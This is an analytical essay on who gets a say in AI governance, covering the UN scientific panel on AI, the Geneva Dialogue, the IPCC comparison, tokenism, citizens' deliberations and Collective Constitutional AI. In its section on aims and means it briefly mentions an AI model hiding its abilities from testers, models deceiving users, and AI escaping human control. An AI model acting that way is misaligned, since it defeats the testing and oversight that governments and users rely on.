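A fellowship can prepare someone from Sudan or Argentina to do AI safety research, but it doesn't give people in those countries a say in what governments decide about AI. Since 2023, governments have set up several bodies to assess AI or discuss how to govern it, and most try to include countries that build no advanced AI. The usual reason is legitimacy, meaning roughly that people have good grounds to accept a body's decisions.

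### Who has a claim to a say

The argument from legitimacy is short:

1. People whom a decision significantly affects have a claim to a say in it.
2. Decisions about advanced AI significantly affect people everywhere.
3. So people everywhere have a claim to a say in those decisions.

Some decisions about AI affect people everywhere. If a company released a model that helped amateurs make a dangerous virus, the resulting epidemic could reach Ghana and Peru, where nobody had a part in the decision.

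It is less clear that being affected by a decision gives a person a claim to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a woman choosing among four suitors. Her choice will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks they should get a vote, because she has a right to decide alone. An AI company might claim the same right over its own models. But owning something does not include a right to impose serious risks on strangers, which is why governments regulate privately owned chemical plants. The argument for giving affected people a say therefore applies only to decisions that put others at substantial risk or that public bodies make on their behalf, but most of AI governance concerns such decisions.

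In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin identified a problem with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends on the options considered, which depends on who is deciding. Suppose American and Chinese officials negotiate alone and discuss only limits on the size of training runs, so nobody proposes requiring companies to test their models in Swahili. Swahili speakers then seem to have little stake in the talks, although they would have gained a lot from that requirement. Goodin concluded that the principle, applied consistently, would include everyone who might be affected by any possible decision, which is nearly everyone on nearly every question. Since this is impractical, he also considered alternatives, such as making those who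 decide compensate the outsiders they harm.

Goodin's conclusion is awkward for a town council but much less so for people who worry about advanced AI, who already believe it affects everyone. The argument doesn't establish how large a say each person should have or who should exercise it for them. Governments are the obvious candidates because they already have diplomats, but they may represent affected people badly. A Kenyan minister who hopes to attract data centres and a Kenyan worker who labels violent text for an AI company could want very different rules. A body could also consult affected groups or randomly chosen citizens directly.

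### Aims, means and the choice of questions

Many questions about AI are technical, and having a stake in the answer doesn't help a person find it. For example, a delegate's country would suffer badly if a model hid its abilities from testers, but that doesn't make the delegate better able to tell whether the model is hiding them.

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose a society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while experts advise on the means. For example, governments might agree on how much risk of an AI-assisted epidemic they will tolerate in exchange for faster medical research, and engineers would then work out which safeguards keep the risk below that level. In later work, Christiano considers how citizens can tell whether experts are serving their aims. Part of his answer is that political parties, interest groups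 and officials include people who understand enough of the experts' work to question it.

However, experts make some choices about aims before they give any advice. A scientific panel can't study everything, so if it spends most of its time on AI systems escaping human control and little on job losses in call centres, it has already judged that the first matters more. The African agenda for AI safety ranks many of the familiar risks in a different order, and no experiment can show which order is right.

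Experts also have to decide how much evidence is enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a panel waits for conclusive proof before warning that models deceive their users, it protects companies from unnecessary rules but puts users at some risk.

These points give affected people a good claim to help choose the questions and the standard of proof, but not a vote on what an experiment found. Ideally, a wide range of people would shape an official body's agenda and review its drafts, while people with the relevant skills would do the analysis.

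### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it.

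The members were chosen in four steps:

1. The UN held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.
2. Staff of three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The United Nations names them as the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO.
3. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 names in early February 2026.
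4. The General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February.

Candidates needed outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. The Secretary-General also had to consider their interdisciplinary perspective, regional and gender balance, countries' levels of technological development, and nominations from governments. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The resolution sets no weights for these criteria. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists that candidates were chosen for their expertise and that geography and gender were also considered (UN News, 2026). With about 65 applicants for each seat, the UN could probably achieve a good deal of balance without losing much expertise, if each region supplied enough strong candidates.

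The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, a far more even balance than in the AI workforce. The table below sorts the nationalities listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members* by UN regional group and compares them with approximate shares of the world's population. "Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

| Regional group | Members | Share of the Panel | Share of world population |
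|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 19% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 58% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 8% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 37.5% | 11% |

By population, Africa has its share of seats and Asia-Pacific has less than half of its share. The limit of two members per nationality makes some shortfall inevitable, since India and China have over a third of the world's people but can hold at most four seats, one more than they have.

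Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, counted members by where they work instead, and found that more than half are based in Europe or North America, including nine in the United States, and only three in Africa. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, for example, works at Princeton, and Rita Orji of Nigeria works at a Canadian university. Kherroubi Garcia points out that people keep their identities when they move, and that experience of two countries can be an advantage. But someone who has spent ten years in New Jersey may know little about how a ministry in Dakar buys software today. Most members are computer scientists or engineers. Kherroubi Garcia counted two physicists and one person each from fields such as law, philosophy, psychology and medicine.

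Because members serve in a personal capacity, the Senegalese member doesn't speak for Senegal, and her seat gives Senegalese citizens no direct say. So the argument from legitimacy supports seats for delegates much better than it supports regional balance among scientists. Regional balance is still useful on a scientific panel because members from different places may choose different questions and know about different evidence, and governments may be more willing to trust a report that people from their own region helped to write.

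### The vote and the objections

The General Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

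The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle AI. The Panel has no power to regulate anyone, so this is a weak objection to the Panel itself. It is stronger as a prediction that governments will later base rules on the Panel's reports.

Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia because he holds a senior post at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. The Panel also includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, so the problem of divided loyalties isn't confined to Russia. Excluding company researchers would make the Panel less competent, because they know things about advanced AI that few outsiders do. The resolution instead requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. It doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures.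 Publishing them would help readers decide how far to trust the Panel on questions where its members' employers have money at stake.

Supporters also made requests. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for developing countries to be fairly included in shaping AI governance. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

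### Who controls the text

An older body, the International AI Safety Report, separates expertise from national balance more sharply. It grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. An advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN oversaw the 2024 interim edition, according to Britain's technology ministry, DSIT (2024). But DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) gives the chair ultimate responsibility for the report and states that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

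The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has the same division of roles as the earlier edition. Bengio and a team of independent researchers wrote it with full discretion over its content, while advisers nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations commented on drafts. A nominee can point out a mistake or a missing topic but can't delete a finding that embarrasses a government. This protects the science well but does less for inclusion, because the national balance is mainly among advisers whose comments the writers can reject.

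The UN Panel's regionally balanced membership controls the text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that its members had full discretion over what their first report included. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. UN staff support the work but do not direct it or approve the findings.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Having him on both bodies brings useful experience but makes them less independent, so governments should count their agreement about a risk as somewhat less than two separate opinions.

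The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. It covers subjects from AI capabilities and security to human rights and child safety. The report found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The Panel's makeup may explain why it gave so much space to divisions between countries, though a different panel might well have done the same, since the International AI Safety Report had already covered the concentration of AI research in a few countries. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

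### New Delhi and Geneva

The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in the series that began at Bletchley Park to be held in the Global South. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said there that AI "must become a medium for inclusion and empowerment". Emmanuel Macron of France and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil also attended. When Modi posed on stage with leading technology executives, The New Indian Express counted 13 men and one woman, Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere. The computer scientist Wendy Hall called the imbalance "amazingly awful" and said half the population was effectively excluded from the conversation, though she was encouraged by how many young Indian women attended.

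The photograph is better evidence of who runs AI companies than of who the organisers allowed to speak. Moving the summit to India gave many more Indians a chance to attend, but it couldn't change who runs the companies. The summit produced a declaration endorsed by nearly 90 countries and international organisations, and several developers promised to improve testing in more languages. Better testing could help people whose languages have weaker safeguards, but both the declaration and the promises are voluntary.

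The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The argument from legitimacy applies more strongly to the Dialogue than to the Panel, because the Dialogue's participants include official delegates. The co-chairs came from two small countries, El Salvador and Estonia. They held consultations for months beforehand, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Civil society groups sent more suggestions than any other kind of participant. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that governments and other organisations could also apply to co-chair the thematic discussions.

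Sources disagree about how many people attended the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs later spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). One figure may count registrations and the other people who came. The principal speakers the ITU announced beforehand were all diplomats or UN officials, although Bengio and Ressa's Panel also presented its report.

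The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary and no binding commitments. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the summary reports growing agreement that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it. IISD lists Guterres's four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Governments are due to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities around the second session, in New York in 2027.

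The Dialogue has given more countries a place in the discussion, but it has not yet changed any rules. It also has little power over the companies developing the most advanced AI. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, told UN News in an interview republished by allAfrica that these developers are concentrated in two countries. Even if all 163 delegations agreed on a safety test, an American or Chinese company could decline to run it unless its own government required it to.

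### What turns a seat into influence

The Geneva Dialogue shows how a well-attended meeting can leave many delegates with little chance to affect it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, giving delegates five days before the Dialogue opened to read it, consult their ministries and decide what to say. On the day of release, the full report was available only in English and French, and officials working in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish had just the executive summary. A large foreign ministry can give such a report to several specialists, but a small one may have a single official who covers AI along with telecoms and data protection.

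Early drafts, staff and translation help delegates respond to proposals, but delegates also need a way to put their own proposals on the agenda. The Dialogue's co-chairs choose its main topics, so the rule that one co-chair must come from a developing country matters more than a few extra speaking slots. At a workshop that the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre ran after the Dialogue, participants asked organisers to be more open about how they shape the agenda and use submissions. The *Civil Society Read Out Report* (Derechos Digitales, 2026), by civil society groups, also recommends ways to make the second session more inclusive.

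Money also limits participation. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* says panel members are unpaid, so serving is easier for people whose employers count it as part of their job. The General Assembly told the secretariat to manage within existing resources, and only encouraged governments, companies and foundations to fund travel for participants from developing countries.

Access to AI models is probably the hardest thing to supply. The resolution gives the Panel no right to inspect a company's models or internal test results, so its members depend largely on published research and on what companies choose to share. A few governments have institutes that test advanced models. Delegates from other countries can question a developer's safety claims but cannot check the answers.

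Two fellowships try to help delegates with some of these barriers. One is the Global Majority AI Fellowship, which the Heinrich Böll Foundation, linked to Germany's Green party, launched to bring civil society experts from the Global South to the Geneva Dialogue. According to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* (2026), it covered international travel, local transport and up to three nights' accommodation, and helped fellows with registration, accreditation and visibility. This removes the most obvious barrier, but by the time applications closed on 18 May, seven weeks before the meeting, most of the consultations were over. The fellowship is meant to connect Geneva with the New York session, and fellows would have more influence if it also paid for their time between the two.

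The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) brings women diplomats to Geneva for a week of training through its Women in AI Fellowship. It does this because only one in three diplomats accredited to arms control and disarmament forums is a woman, according to UNIDIR. The fellowship had 102 applicants in 2024 and 262 in 2025. In June 2026 it took 33 fellows, representing 32 countries and one regional organisation, from more than 200 applicants (UNIDIR, 2026). They studied how AI works, its military uses and the relevant international law, and practised negotiating in simulations. The training mainly builds interactional expertise, which is what a diplomat needs. It also covers military AI, which the UN Panel and the Dialogue leave out.

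UNIDIR's 2024 call required a strong command of English and offered full funding for only half of the 20 planned places, with priority for developing countries. The published evidence of success is very positive feedback from fellows. UNIDIR could learn more by checking, a year or two later, whether fellows had spoken in negotiations, proposed wording or joined a drafting group more often than similar applicants who just missed a place.

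### What happened at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long tried to balance its authorship. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau selects authors by expertise while also considering region and gender. For the assessment that began in 2018, the IPCC chose 721 authors and review editors from 90 countries. The share from developing countries or economies in transition (mostly former communist states) rose from 37% in the previous round to 44%, and the share of women rose from 21% to 33%. In 2025 the IPCC selected 664 people from 111 countries for the next assessment. About half were from developing countries or economies in transition, and nearly half were women.

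A determined organisation can therefore change its membership a great deal in little more than a decade. Developing countries and economies in transition have over 80% of the world's population and are still underrepresented in the IPCC by that measure, but the gap would be much smaller if the comparison were with the world's climate scientists.

Counting by nationality makes the IPCC look more diverse than it is, as it does the UN Panel. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera et al., 2016) found that American and British institutions dominated the training of those who wrote the volume on reducing emissions, and that a small number of people were at the centre of the network of co-authors. An author from a poorer country may have learned the subject in the same departments as everyone else. This doesn't make the author less competent, but it makes the range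 of approaches narrower than the list of countries suggests.

A harder problem is that the IPCC, like the UN Panel, reviews existing research. *Funding flows for climate change research on Africa* (Overland et al., 2022) found that research on Africa received 3.8% of the world's climate research funding between 1990 and 2020. Institutions in Europe and North America got 78% of that money, and African institutions got less than 15%. An African author can insist that a chapter cover African droughts, but can't cite studies that nobody funded. The UN Panel will face the same problem with AI harms in countries where nobody has measured them.

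A seat on an official body also doesn't guarantee an equal part in its discussions. *Climate for women in climate science* (Gay-Antaki and Liverman, 2018) surveyed more than 100 women who had been IPCC authors. Many described a good experience, but others felt poorly represented or heard. They named gender as a barrier, along with race, nationality, command of English and academic discipline. The survey covered only women who had become authors, not those who were never nominated or who turned the work down.

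The IPCC gives governments more power over its wording than either AI body does. Scientists write the long reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to prevent changes that contradict the science. This gives every country a say and makes the summary hard for governments to disown, but it is slow and lets a few countries weaken sentences they dislike. Line-by-line approval would be a poor choice for AI at present because the evidence changes within months and the governments with the most to lose from a critical finding also host the leading companies.

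### How to recognise tokenism

Tokenism is including members of a group for appearance, without influence on the result. Influence is hard to see directly, because nobody knows what a committee would have written without a particular member. Some signs of tokenism are easier to observe:

- Organisers invite people after they have settled the agenda or most of the text.
- The new members speak at the opening ceremony but have no place in the drafting group.
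- Nobody replies to their comments, or drafters reject their comments much more often than similar ones from other members.
- They get documents later than others do, or have to pay for travel that others get free.
- Organisers expect one person to speak for a whole continent, or for all women.

Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Drafters may reject a comment because it is wrong, and a member who loses an argument after a fair hearing is not a token. Several signs that recur together over several meetings are much harder to explain away. A photograph of 13 men and one woman is likewise poor evidence about Pineau's influence, and would have been even if it had shown seven of each.

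Comparing rejected comments is the most informative test, and the IPCC makes something like it possible by publishing reviewers' comments on its drafts and the drafters' replies. A researcher could sample comments from different regions, hide the reviewers' names and countries, and ask independent specialists which ones deserved a change to the text. If drafters had accepted 60% of the well-founded comments from Europe and 30% of those from Africa, the African reviewers would have a strong complaint. Similar rates would be evidence against the assumption that the African reviewers were included only for appearance. The UN Panel could allow the same check before its 2027 report by inviting comments on a draft and publishing them with its replies.

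## Asking members of the public after informing them

Delegates to a meeting such as the UN's Global Dialogue speak for governments, which may want different things from AI than their citizens do. A government or company can ask citizens directly, but most people have had little reason to form a view on, say, how much an AI agent should do without permission. A mini-public is a randomly selected group of citizens who learn about a subject, discuss it and then give a judgement. It is meant to show what the public would think if everyone had the time and information to consider the question properly.

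### How a mini-public works

There are two common kinds. The members of a citizens' assembly agree on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, participants answer the same questions before and after the discussion and don't have to agree on anything. Both kinds go through roughly the same steps:

1. Organisers invite a large random sample of the population. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, started with 7,000 random addresses from the national statistics office.
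2. From the people who accept, organisers choose a panel whose mix of ages, sexes, education levels and regions resembles the population's.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each option. Outside advisers check it for balance first.
4. Participants discuss the options in small groups, where a moderator makes sure that everyone has a chance to speak.
5. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
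6. An assembly votes on its recommendations and publishes a report. In a deliberative poll, participants answer the original questions again, and organisers compare the two sets of answers.

Members of a mini-public receive a briefing and hear from experts, whereas an opinion poll records what people already think. Members are also selected at random. In an open consultation, organisers hear from whoever chooses to respond, and in a stakeholder meeting, they invite people who represent an interest.

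Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, used all four methods to gather views on rules for AI in healthcare. Its open call drew responses from 760 people and institutions (MHRA, 2026), while a health charity ran separate deliberative sessions with members of the public. Even unanimous agreement among the respondents would not have shown what the British public wants. But a hospital engineer who answered the call might describe a fault that no randomly chosen citizen would know about, so an open call can be the better way to find problems. The MHRA promised that the findings would inform its commission's recommendations, due later in summer 2026.

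### Who ends up on the panel

Random selection does not guarantee that a small group gets a seat. If a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a purely random panel of n people includes none of its members is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a group makes up 3% of the population, a randomly selected panel of 40 has about a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰) of including none of its members and about a two-in-three chance of including at most one. With a panel of 100, the chance of including none is about 5%.

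Stratified selection deals with this by dividing the population into groups and filling a set number of seats from each. A group with 3% of the population would be due 1.2 of the 40 seats, so it would get one. Organisers who want to hear more from the group can oversample it by giving it more seats than its share, for example four.

Oversampling a small group affects how organisers should count the answers. Suppose a 40-member panel includes four people from a group that makes up 3% of the population. All four oppose a proposal, and 27 of the other 36 members support it. A simple count gives 67.5% support. To estimate support in the whole population, organisers must weight each group by its real size, which gives 0.97 × 75%, or about 73%. An assembly that wants the smaller group to have more influence on its recommendations may prefer the simple count, but it shouldn't present that number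 as an estimate of public opinion.

Four members are still too few to show what the whole group thinks. If the group is evenly divided on a question, four randomly chosen members will all agree about one time in eight. A panel with one deaf member can learn how that person feels about AI glasses that caption speech, but not whether other deaf people disagree. Organisers who need to know what the group thinks should consult many more of its members separately. The MHRA did something like this when it worked with National Voices, a coalition of health charities, to reach underrepresented groups.

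Stratifying by age and sex also doesn't correct for people who decline because the subject bores or frightens them. If only people who are curious about AI accept, a panel can match the census and still be unrepresentative. Organisers can reduce this problem by paying participants, and by asking about attitudes to AI during recruitment and balancing the panel on those too.

### What people learned about AI glasses

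The most detailed recent results come from a deliberative poll on AI wearables, held in the United States and India, that Meta commissioned from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 319 Americans discussed proposals about AI glasses in online video groups, where software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened if anyone was rude. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts.

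| American participants who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly described "frontier AI" | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| Knew what a language model's "hallucinations" are | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| Knew how AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| Knew what kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |
| Opposed glasses that decide for themselves what to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Wanted glasses to record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% |
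| Wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% |
| Wanted no rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |

Participants learned what the terms mean but not much about how the technology works. Their opinions mostly became firmer. Opposition to glasses that automatically select what to record rose by 18 percentage points, but support fell by only about two. The rest of the increase came from fewer people saying they didn't know or were in the middle. On several other questions, such as whether governments should decide how people use the glasses in public, average opinion hardly changed.

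The deliberation may not have caused all of these changes. A control group that did not take part also answered both surveys, which should allow researchers to separate the effect of the event from that of news stories or of seeing the same quiz twice. But the published report compares the two groups only before the event, when they were much alike, so readers can't tell from it how much the control group's answers changed.

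People who drop out can distort such results too. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, an abstract on a national deliberative poll, reports that 570 people were in the treatment and control groups and 271 completed the survey after the deliberation. If the others dropped out because they disliked the event or lost interest, the responses of those who remained would make it look more successful than it was.

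Research on other subjects gives more reason to think that deliberation itself can change minds. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites studies in which participants learned measurably and average opinions shifted substantially, and others in which people on opposite sides of complicated policy questions moved closer together. These effects are likely to be weaker when a question has become a symbol of political identity.

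A change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group, whichever of three ways participants had prepared. People may have learned from one another, or those with unusual views may have given in. Individual questionnaires at the end make it easier for someone to keep disagreeing than a show of hands would.

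### Other deliberations since 2025

In the same month as the wearables poll, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberation on AI agents for Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's announcement, *People Shaping AI*, reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms rather than assume them. The announcement doesn't give figures for participants' views before and after the deliberation.

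A month earlier, the lab had held a deliberative poll on a Colorado law that regulates algorithms used in decisions about people's jobs, housing and healthcare. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado sample is small enough that its estimate of statewide support for a proposal could be about 14 percentage points too high or too low by chance alone.

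In December 2025 the lab and the Hoover Institution helped to organise a symposium in Washington on public attitudes to AI. Hoover reports the views on AI policy of two members of Congress who attended, but no commitment from either to act on a deliberation's findings.

European assemblies have covered broader subjects. A Swiss assembly of 40 members made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. The center hopes the report will guide policymakers, but a university can't commit a government to anything, so the proposals depend on politicians taking an interest.

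The European Commission has more power to act on the advice it receives. It convened about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states to discuss democratic resilience, including AI, over three months. They made 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said these would inform its work, which does not commit it to adopting any of them.

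Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to prepare for referendums, including the one that legalised abortion in 2018. An Irish parliamentary committee called for one on AI in its first interim report, then again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The repeated call suggests that the government had not acted on the first.

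The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, reaches far more countries. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes Global Dialogues as a collection of responses from thousands of people in over 70 countries, which anyone can use. The project asks people about their attitudes to AI and specific scenarios, and its partners in companies and governments can add questions. This makes it closer to a recurring survey than a mini-public.

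Global Dialogues can show where people in different countries disagree, but it is weaker evidence of what they would want after hearing the arguments. People who answer an online survey are also likely to be more comfortable with technology than others in their country. The project aims, among other things, to inform specific decisions about AI development. OpenAI hosted an event for the winners of a competition to build things with the data, which shows some interest from a developer but isn't evidence that OpenAI changed a model in response.

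### A model trained on public statements

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project made the best-known attempt to turn public opinion directly into an AI model's behaviour. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A model picks which of two possible answers better fits these principles, and training rewards that kind of answer. Anthropic's staff had compiled the company's existing constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced it with one based on statements from the public.

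For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company didn't track. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI because participants in a pilot had struggled. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That assumption is doubtful, since the other 42% could well have had different worries. The model's behaviour could still affect these people.

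Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They received instructions but no balanced briefing, and they didn't question experts or talk in groups, so this was not a full mini-public.

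The researchers then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot could not report anything. That was a reasonable technical decision at the time, but it meant the public's vote had no effect on an important question about privacy and policing. An AI agent that can send email could report a crime, so a developer repeating the exercise today would have to let the public decide.

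To choose among the rest, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and the final cut-off was 0.723. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and fail. If the first group were twice the size of the second, this would mean rejecting a statement that about 77% of all participants supported.

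*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because the scoring prevents the larger opinion group from outvoting the smaller one. But the two groups came from voting patterns rather than demographics, so a religious or ethnic minority whose members were spread across both groups would have had no such protection.

The researchers, not the public, also chose the cut-off. They set it so that the new constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they thought a list of similar length was more likely to work in training. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

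About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute differences between the models to the principles.

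- The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and people who compared them found them about equally helpful.
- The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.
- Its answers to political survey questions resembled those of Americans slightly less, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often.
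- When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are confident that the landing happened. The standard model refused to answer.

People also compared how harmless the models were. The difference was barely significant, and the paper labels the scores "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better.

None of these tests measured how closely the public model followed the principles people voted for. *C3AI* (2025) still described this as an open question for constitutional models. The experiment shows that public statements can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but it does not show that the model behaves as the public asked.

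The research had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The company kept the rest of its own constitution, and the public had no power to make it adopt their other principles.

### Whether organisers decide the answer

Critics of mini-publics argue that whoever writes the briefing and chooses the options can get the result they want. Some evidence supports this. Stanford has asked participants in Meta's forums, before and after the discussion, whether AI has a positive impact on their lives. The share who said yes rose in all ten national results from 2023 to 2025, which cover nine countries, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. People may like AI more once they understand it, but a slightly too favourable briefing would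 produce the same pattern, and a company that sells AI products paid for these events. In the 2025 poll on glasses, 20% of American participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

But the same participants turned more strongly against glasses that record without the user's involvement and against having no rules in public. A company steering the discussion to win approval for its products would probably have wanted the opposite. The choice of questions may be a more serious problem. Participants could say who should decide how people use AI glasses, but in the proposals they rated, it was a given that companies would keep making the glasses.

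A South Korean case is stronger evidence that organisers don't always get the result they want. In 2017 the government paused construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked 471 citizens in a deliberative poll whether to finish them. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against nuclear power. After studying the arguments and meeting for three days, about 60% of participants voted to resume construction, and the government did so.

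Organisers could test for bias by giving randomly chosen groups different briefings, one written by supporters of a proposal and one by its opponents. If the groups ended up with similar opinions, critics would have less reason to worry about the wording. Letting participants add their own options would also help reduce bias in the choice of questions.

Replacing the participants with AI models would not solve the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built AI agents from the survey records of real people in the Korean poll. The agents failed to reproduce either the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

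### Whether anyone acts on the results

Companies also have reasons to consult the public even if they don't follow its advice. Rose (2026), who works at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Rose means this as a point in favour, but a company could get both benefits from the publicity alone.

The companies' published statements about the forum on AI agents do little to allay this suspicion. Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the results underlined the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the findings at some length but doesn't name a product that changed because of them, although Meta says elsewhere that it implements what it learns from its forums. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies made changes without announcing them or were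 already planning to do what participants wanted.

Governments sometimes do act after such deliberations. In March 2024, Taiwan held a deliberative poll with about 450 people on AI and false information online. In July, its legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers' identities. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has given the deliberation some of the credit. Scam advertisements using fake celebrity videos were already a political problem in Taiwan, so the law might have passed anyway, but the deliberation at least gave legislators evidence of public support.

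When a company publishes the full results, critics can use them even if the company cares only about its reputation. Anyone can now check whether Meta's glasses record only when the user tells them to, as 85.5% of American participants wanted. A sponsor that wants people to trust its motives should promise beforehand to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, say which ones it rejects and why, and report a year later on the rest. If it won't, participants risk being included as tokens, as happens on some official committees.

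### What informed citizens can judge

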